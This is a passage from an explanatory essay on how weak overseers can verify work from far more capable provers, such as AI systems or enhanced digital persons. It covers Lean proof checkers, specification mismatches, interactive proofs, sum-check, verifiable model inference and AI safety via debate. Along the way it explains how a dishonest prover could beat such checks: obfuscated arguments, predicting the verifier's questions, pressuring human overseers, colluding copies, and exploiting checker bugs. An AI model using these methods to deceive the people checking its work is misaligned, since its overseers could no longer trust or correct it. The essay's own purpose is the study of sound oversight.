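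Lean's developers responded with more and better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote and then proved consistent under close human supervision. "Consistent" here means that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. It can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The proof is slightly circular because the old kernel checked it, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To guard against those bugs, the developers made a second version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner adds that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bugs unless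 somebody asked it to.

The checker could still make mistakes. But because it is one small program that never changes, overseers could spend years examining it, and they won't have that long for each new argument from a mind smarter than they are.

### Proofs that nobody understands

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, is the clearest case of a weak checker approving work beyond its users' abilities. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in clock-style arithmetic. It states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It implies that for many practical optimisation problems, no quick method can do much better than the approximate methods people already use.

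The day after the release, Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) was fairly sure the proof was correct because it came with a Lean version. He also thought that no human yet understood it, or almost any of the other results released with it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. At first she thought the paper read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics", and she needed an AI model's help to extract its main claims. By the end of October, after studying it with other specialists and the model, she probably understood it as well as anyone. Her three-hour public lecture in November still didn't reach the soundness analysis, a central part of the argument.

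There was an earlier example on a smaller scale. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean without fully understanding the proof.

Authors may not understand their results either. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or their field. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The committee also limited authors to five papers each, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous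 two years.

Volume is also a problem. OpenAI's release contained 722 papers, and one topologist complained to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematicians now had to check them all or concede that the conjectures were proved. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, couldn't point to an error in several papers because they were too vague to count as proofs. Sending back every paper without Lean code would solve this. It would have caught the three papers that OpenAI soon withdrew over a misplaced minus sign. But more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so this rule would also have set aside many results that are probably true.

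### Proof-carrying code

Overseers care more about conduct than about theorems, and in 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee showed how to apply the same idea to what a program does. They called their method proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a visiting program must never read or write outside its own memory. A tool on the owner's computer scans the program's code and produces a logical formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy. The program must come with a proof of that formula, which a small checker tests before the code runs. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

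The owner doesn't have to trust the visitor or understand the code, and the visitor does most of the work. On these terms, an enhanced person could submit a program of any sophistication to a shared computer.

Proofs of this kind used to be too laborious for most software, but AI is changing that. De Moura described an example in a March 2026 talk, *Lean*. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input".

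### Saying what was meant

The AI proved less about zlib than the word "correct" suggests. De Moura (2026) displayed the theorem that May in another talk titled *Lean*. It states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the same data, at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte. A program that returned the data without compressing it could satisfy that theorem, and so could one that took a century to finish. Ordinary tests covered some of what the theorem left out, but somebody had to choose those tests, just as somebody had to choose the theorem.

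The specification is the exact statement of what the checker should check. If it is wrong, even a perfect proof is no help. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts it as a valid statement, though it would reject any proof of it. The dangerous mistakes are formal statements that are true but weaker than the ones people wanted.

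Such mismatches are common. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in that code, though OpenAI never claimed that they did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Comparator, a tool listed on the Lean software index Reservoir, guards against one version of this problem. The verifier writes the theorem and the permitted axioms in a separate file, and Comparator checks the submitted proof against them, so the prover can't swap in an easier theorem unnoticed.

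Even then, a person has to read the statement, which can be hard work. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, written by an AI, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. That is reasonable evidence if the prover is honest, but a dishonest prover could choose definitions to make the proof work.

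Outside mathematics, there may be no precise statement of what an answer must satisfy. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* imagines an AI giving them a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for their long-term values. The commenter couldn't check the proof, because nobody understands their own values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about those values are right. The commenter also says that specifying exactly what you want from a piece of software can take as much work as writing it. Another commenter adds that choosing a fridge isn't a hard computing problem in the sense of complexity theory, since nobody can describe a computation that would solve it even with unlimited time.

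Some laws are just as hard to specify. A brilliant citizen could obey many formal versions of a ban on manipulation and still do what the legislators meant to forbid. A smarter overseer might write better versions, but could also write one the legislators can't check. So the people who choose the rules still need to understand them, even if a machine that understands nothing can enforce them.

### Claims without proofs

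A verifier has to compare most factual claims with what it already knows, because they have no proof for a kernel to check. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured how well language models do this. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on them. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, recognition also survived better than recall.

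But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models still accepted the old answer when asked to check it, even though they also accepted the new answer and gave it in response to open questions. Nothing in their training had indicated that the old fact was no longer true.

The gap also appears in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice gives the true score, Bob gives a false one, and the model judges each claim separately, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise, it accepts both or neither.

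Those false scores weren't chosen to deceive, however. If a model accepts 12% of false claims and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten false claims 72% of the time, and a clever liar would do better by choosing the claims well. The same study suggests how, since models were worse at rejecting a song's false chart position when the song had held that position a week earlier or later. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept both true and false claims when it thought for longer. A second opinion is also less reassuring than it sounds. Even on share prices, where OpenAI's and Google's models were each right more than 90% of the time, both were wrong together more than twice as often as they would be by chance.

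## How a weak verifier can test a powerful prover by asking questions

The prover writes a certificate, and the verifier only reads it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, compared this to a proof "written down in a book" and proposed also studying proofs "explained in class", where the audience can interrupt. A verifier who can ask questions and toss coins can confirm many claims that probably have no short certificate, including claims that a problem has no solution.

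### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has no reason to trust it. The verifier must finish quickly, in the same sense as for NP, but it can toss coins and base each question on the answers so far. The procedure must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted except with a small stated probability. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover and, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff note, only has to trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

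*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with networks of dots and lines. Two networks have the same shape if you can relabel the dots of one to get the other. That relabelling is a certificate that the shapes are the same, but nobody knows of a short certificate that always works when they are different. The verifier can instead test whether they are different by questioning the prover. It secretly picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin, scrambles the labels, and asks the prover which one it picked.

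If the two networks have different shapes, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was scrambled. If they have the same shape, the scrambled network could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and it will be right half the time. A lying prover has less than one chance in a million of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20. Extra intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because the scrambled network contains no information about how the coin landed.

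The coin toss has to stay secret from the prover in this example. But Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each toss as soon as the verifier makes it. Only future tosses have to stay secret.

### The sum-check protocol

One of the most useful interactive proofs is the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum has a particular total. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced it in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*.

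We can turn many other claims into claims about sums. In a logical formula, we can write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "A and B" with the product ab, and replace "not A" with 1 − a. The formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over all possible inputs therefore counts the solutions, and a total of zero means there are none. This lets a verifier confirm, without trying every combination of numbers, that none reaches a given target.

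For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the true sum is 6. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning you keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 6.
2. The prover leaves the first input open, calls it X, and adds up over the second input. This gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 1, which it sends to the verifier.
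3. The verifier checks that the values of 4X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and they do, since 1 + 5 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and works out that 4 × 10 + 1 = 41. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 41.
4. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 10 + 21Y. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 31, which add up to 41. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and gets 10 + 105 = 115, which leaves a remainder of 18.
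5. The verifier works out g(10, 5) for itself. It is 10 + 100 + 5 = 115, which also leaves 18, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It can't send 4X + 1, because the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The verifier rejects anything that isn't a line, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 5X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 6. Two different lines meet at most once, even modulo 97, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on and its false claim will go undetected.

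If the verifier picks 10 instead, the prover has committed itself to 51 when the true value is 41, so it has to lie again. It might send 10 + 31Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. When the verifier picks 5, this line gives 165, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 97. But g(10, 5) leaves a remainder of 18, so the verifier rejects. However clever the prover is, its chance of getting lucky is at most 1/97 in each round, and so at most 2/97, or about 2%, overall.

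*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) shows that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/p, where v is the number of variables in the polynomial g, d is the highest power to which any variable appears, and p is how many numbers the verifier picks from. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, and a computer adding a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. The verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. If d is 1, the prover sends just two numbers a round.

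A modulus of 97 would be useless here, since 100/97 is more than 1. Thaler says that practical systems usually choose from a set of between 2^128 and 2^256 numbers. Even with 2^128 numbers, a lie about this sum would go undetected with a probability of about 3 × 10^−37.

### What the verifier can confirm

Complexity theorists have worked out exactly which problems a quick verifier can handle this way, and the answer depends on which provers it can question.

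| Whom the verifier questions | Class of problems | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Two provers who can't communicate | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, which may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check |
| Two provers who can't communicate but share quantum entanglement | RE | Problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, but may run forever when the answer is "no" |

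"Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The result for one prover is called IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Adi Shamir completed its proof using the technique behind sum-check. PSPACE includes questions about perfect play, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. So a prover could convince a weak player that a position is winning, even if the player couldn't understand the strategy. The result also means that no single prover can convince a quick verifier of answers to problems outside PSPACE with these guarantees.

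Two provers are more useful than one because the verifier can compare their answers, as police do with suspects questioned in separate rooms. Ji and colleagues give an example that amounts to splitting a crowd into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. Suppose everyone has the same number of enemies, and the best split separates either at least 90% of the pairs or at most 60%. The verifier picks a random pair of enemies. For each prover, it separately chooses one of the two people and asks which group that person belongs to.

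Half the time, both provers get the same person and have to agree. The rest of the time, they get two different people and have to disagree. If some split separates 90% of the pairs, the provers can memorise it and pass at least 95% of the time (½ + ½ × 0.9). If the best split separates only 60%, they pass at most 90% of the time, because neither knows what the other was asked, so they can't adjust their answers to match. By repeating the test, the verifier can tell which case is true. It never sees the whole split, so the crowd could be far too large for it to list. This helps explain why two provers can convince a verifier of claims whose certificates are exponentially long.

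Entanglement is a quantum connection that lets separated provers coordinate their answers better than any plan made in advance, though it can't carry messages. In one game, provers without it win at most 75% of the time, while entangled provers can win about 85%. Although entanglement might have mainly helped dishonest provers, Ji and colleagues proved in 2020 that verifiers can exploit it too (MIP* = RE). They turn any program into a game that entangled provers can always win if the program eventually stops, but can win at most half the time if it doesn't.

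The halting problem has no general solution. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) points out that a procedure with a time limit could still certify that a program stops, even if the program has none. The procedure can't certify that a program never stops, and the provers may need an enormous amount of entanglement.

### Spot checks and delegated computation

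A verifier can also toss coins to decide which parts of a written proof to read. This works poorly with ordinary proofs. If one line in a million is wrong, checking 20 random lines has a 0.002% chance of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof uses a redundant format that makes errors much easier to detect. The verifier reads a few symbols at random, always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent spot checks would miss a false claim less than once in a million. In 1992 researchers proved that every problem in NP has proofs of this kind, and that the number of symbols the verifier reads doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

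But the prover mustn't be able to change the proof after it learns which symbols the verifier wants. One solution is for the prover to first send a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes everything it later reveals. This weakens the guarantee. As Thaler explains, false claims can now have convincing "proofs", but finding one would take an impractically large amount of computing power. Computer scientists call such systems arguments to distinguish them from interactive proofs. An overseer who relies on one assumes that no enhanced person can break the cryptography, so the capability gap matters again. Arguments are still hard to avoid if the proofs must be short. According to ZKProof (2020), a group that develops standards for this technology, there is strong evidence that some problems in NP have no interactive proofs shorter than their certificates.

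The theory also tended to assume provers with impossible powers. In the 100-variable example, even an honest prover may have to go through about 2^100 terms. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; the full version of a 2008 paper) showed how to avoid this for ordinary computations handed to an untrusted machine. The honest prover's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the computation, and the verifier does little more than read the input. Soundness still holds however powerful a dishonest prover is.

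The verifier saves the most work when the computation can be split into many parts that run at once. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but if you add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, you need only 20 stages. The verifier's work grows with the number of stages, so it may save nothing when each step depends on the one before.

Companies can now do this for large language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system, built partly on sum-check, which proves that a particular 32-billion-parameter model produced a particular reply. Proving 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. A verifier can check the proof in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, and the chance of accepting a false proof is about 2^−103 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

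A year earlier, *DiFR* (2025) had quoted an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, and called the approach impractical. Some of the improvement comes from proving the whole reply at once, since the old estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Solberg reports that Anthropic's similar system, FlashProve, can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. Its designers proved in Lean that its protocol is sound.

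Proving still takes much more work than checking. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a gap of about a thousandfold for proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a model with further training.

The proof also has to be about an exactly defined computation. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so their results can change with the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time. The proof shows only that the model produced the reply, so a false reply can have an equally valid proof.

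### Proving a claim without revealing anything else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and teaches it nothing else (Vadhan, 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*). Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made "nothing else" precise by asking whether the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover's help. They imagined a reporter who wants to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up conversations just like the ones they would have with the officer, the call would be a waste of time.

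An honest verifier learns nothing from the test with scrambled networks beyond the truth of the claim, because it already knows the answer to each question it asks. But a dishonest verifier could send a third network and learn which of the two it matches. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff describe the same weakness in a different example in the 1989 version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They call a proof zero-knowledge only if it reveals nothing more than the claim's truth even to a verifier who cheats.

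Such proofs can protect secrets that a certificate would reveal. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes can prove that the result has exactly two different prime factors without saying what they are. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every problem in NP has zero-knowledge proofs if secure encryption exists. A citizen might therefore be able to prove that they had obeyed some precisely written law without letting anyone inspect their mind.

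### Could an overseer question a person this way?

A verifier in the sum-check protocol has to know exactly what the polynomial g is. Some rules for digital persons could be nearly as exact, such as a list of programs that a shared computer may run. But nobody knows how to write "don't manipulate voters" as a polynomial. Even when the rule is exact, a proof that it was followed doesn't show that the data it starts from are true. Société Générale could have proved that it had added up its records correctly and still missed Kerviel's fictitious trades, because the records were false.

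Random questions catch a lying prover largely because of the algebra. A prover who lies about one term out of 2^100 has to send a line that differs from the true one at every point except perhaps one, so almost any random question exposes the lie. Human stories don't have this structure, so a suspect can change one hour of an alibi and leave the rest true, and questions about the rest won't reveal the lie.

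The questions also have to be unpredictable. Suppose the prover who claims that the sum is 7 knows that the verifier will pick 10. It can send 55X + 73, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 201, which leaves a remainder of 7. At 10 this line gives 623, which leaves a remainder of 41, the true value. The prover can then tell the truth for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier will accept the false claim. A much smarter mind might predict a human questioner's choices this well, but the overseer can choose questions by rolling dice, so this is probably the easiest of the conditions to meet.

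The verifier must also follow its program. A prover can't flatter or threaten a machine that only compares numbers, but it may be able to do both to an official who can overrule the machine. In a digital society, the most capable citizens might have built the computer that the verifier runs on, or know how to break into it. Questioning two provers also requires isolating them from each other. The theory allows copies of one person to agree on a story beforehand, but not to exchange messages once the questions start. This is harder to prevent on networked computers than in separate cells.

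Finally, proofs take computing power. Sable's proofs take much more of it than running the model does. If the ratio were the same for a digital person, one who spent as much computing power on proofs as on thinking could prove only about 2% of their thoughts. It would make more sense to prove a few important acts. Even proving every thought would show only that the person's mind had run correctly, which it could do while planning a murder.

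When nobody can state the rule exactly, the verifier has no formula for producing questions that liars will fail. It might instead get its questions from someone capable enough to know where the lie is. Debate, a relative of interactive proofs, is based on this idea and has two strong parties argue opposite sides.

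## Debate: letting two strong minds expose each other's errors

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Debate relies on small judgements, such as whether one sentence of a contract is fair, which a judge can often make without being able to write a formula for fairness.

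### The rules

Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater uses the most damaging reply available. The debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. A spectator at a professional Go game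 also sees only one path, but the winner is probably the better player, even if the spectator couldn't have found any of the moves.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Narrowing a claim to one fact

Suppose Alice says there are 12 prime numbers from 0 to 31, when there are 11. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't want to test all 32. So Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that one, and so on.

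| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice's counts have to add up at every step, so she can move the extra prime around but can't get rid of it. After five challenges she is claiming that 27 is prime. The judge divides 27 by 3 and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement whichever halves he challenged.

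The method works just as well for very long lists. For the roughly 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the judge needs 100 rounds of addition and one primality test. But each debater would need roughly 2^50 steps, or about a million billion, using the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite.

### The PSPACE theorem

A judge working alone can decide the problems in P. If one debater supplies a certificate, the judge can decide the problems in NP. With two debaters, Alice makes a proposal and Bob objects, so Alice can be sure of winning only if some proposal survives every possible objection. Each further turn allows harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a quick judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. The proof is short because complexity theorists already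 knew that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of alternating moves where the answer is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win.

A single prover can already convince a quick verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, so a second debater doesn't extend the range of problems that can be checked. Its advantage is that it lets debate use human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. A human judge is such a black box. Debate still works because the second debater finds the disputed step, and the judge only has to give an opinion on that step.

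Sometimes an overseer doesn't need the rival. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods for a single prover to convince a verifier even when the computation relies on human judgements. In one, the verifier checks a random sample of those judgements, which works if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction of them were wrong. But Chen and colleagues explain that no single-prover method works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every one of a million judgements, the prover can hide a lie in any of them.

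### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can say something ambiguous early on and later claim to have meant whatever is most convenient. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a remedy called cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and its opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a definite error to attack, or risk contradicting itself. With perfect play, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class a verifier can reach by questioning two provers that can't communicate with each other.

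Digital persons would be easy to cross-examine in this way because they can be copied. But each saved copy would also be a person, whom the court would be detaining for questioning.

### Making honesty affordable

Like much of the theory of interactive proofs, these theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed part of this assumption with what they call doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the simplest version:

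1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using at most one human judgement.

If the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. This is encouraging for overseers, because an honest debater who can follow every step can beat a much more capable liar.

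Human judgements also vary from person to person, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow for this. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as clearly flawed and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The guarantee is useful only if small errors in these estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

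The method's main weakness is that Alice has to write out an argument that a patient human could check step by step. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that no human can follow. If it solves a problem in a million of its own steps, and the version for humans takes the square of that number, Alice has to write a trillion steps. An enhanced person would have the same trouble explaining an idea to an ordinary court.

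### Flaws that nobody can find

Alice could save effort by stating only the main steps and expanding whichever one Bob challenges, as she did with the primes. This works if Bob knows which step to challenge. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

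Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X that she picks and none above it. A quick test shows both debaters that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so they know that at least one of her statements is false. But if Bob could reliably tell which one, he could find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to do that. He can only guess, however many times Alice subdivides the ranges.

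A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano also describe one that is harder to spot. Alice picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats this with other claims. If her answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. At least one is then almost certainly false, but Alice doesn't know which, and Bob may not either.

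The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If it has one flaw, the judge has to check 5,000 random steps to have an even chance of finding it. A dishonest opponent can also insist that a sound argument has a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would take many flaws to break. They believe that many important decisions don't have such arguments. An expert may rightly be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could check.

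### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge the last one. Bob's error at each stage is the gap between his estimate and what his next estimates imply or, at the last stage, the human's judgement. Alice gains in proportion to that error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.

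Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

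According to the theorem, an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a limited doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study gives at most a 4% doubt about the claim. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to a 100% doubt about the conclusion.

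An honest prover whose only argument is a long, delicate chain of reasoning will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They also suggest people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on combining many vague judgements precisely.

The protocol also requires a lot of work from Bob. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, and Bob has to work much harder to make sure lying earns less than that. The bound on his work also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims at a time, which is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten.

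Bob can't be weak, either, because in the proof he consults Alice's strategy many times, as if he could run copies of her. The judge may be far less capable than Alice, but somebody on the judge's side has to match her. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by Debate Query Complexity. This is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate combined, that a judge must inspect to decide the question correctly.

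The computation behind an answer can be modeled as a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes down the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that address, then Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. With about a billion gates, the address takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits in total. In general, for a network of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

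They prove that for every problem a quick judge can decide by debate, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put this at around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum, since a judge needs at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. The proof's upper limit also depends on the number of gates in the network, but even with 10^18 gates it would be only 63 bits.

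However, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of flaws that nobody can find. It also leaves out how much the judge has to understand, since it counts only what the judge reads. A judge who reads three bits still needs to know exactly what the gate was supposed to do.

### Interested parties and rival experts

Economists had studied a similar problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers people who try to sway a decision maker with verifiable information. A car seller, for example, may hide the service record but can't forge it. A shrewd buyer assumes a hidden record is bad, so sellers with good records show them. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition among the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is this shrewd and also knows which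 facts matter and what the parties want. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough.

It can be enough on the further condition that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever the truth is. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information then comes out. An overseer who can't work out what an enhanced person might be hiding therefore needs to find somebody who gains by revealing it.

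In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman starts with an even weaker judge, a novice who has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and must choose between two experts who disagree. He compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a novice can look at the experts' track records and at what each has to gain, but needs reliable information about them from another source. An enhanced person might have no track record at their new level of ability, or might stay honest for years to profit from one large lie. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem.

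Debate requires more of the judge than Goldman requires of his novice, because the judge has to settle the last question on its merits. But the judge doesn't have to know anything about the debaters' characters. If the dispute never reaches a question the judge can answer, the judge is in the same position as the novice.

### Debates that truth loses

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simplified debate in which the world is a long list of facts. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each, and they don't lie about the facts because the judge could check. The judge updates correctly on each fact but will hear only a limited number. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

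A debate reaches the right answer if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because an honest debater can reveal them all. If there is one more relevant fact than turns, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

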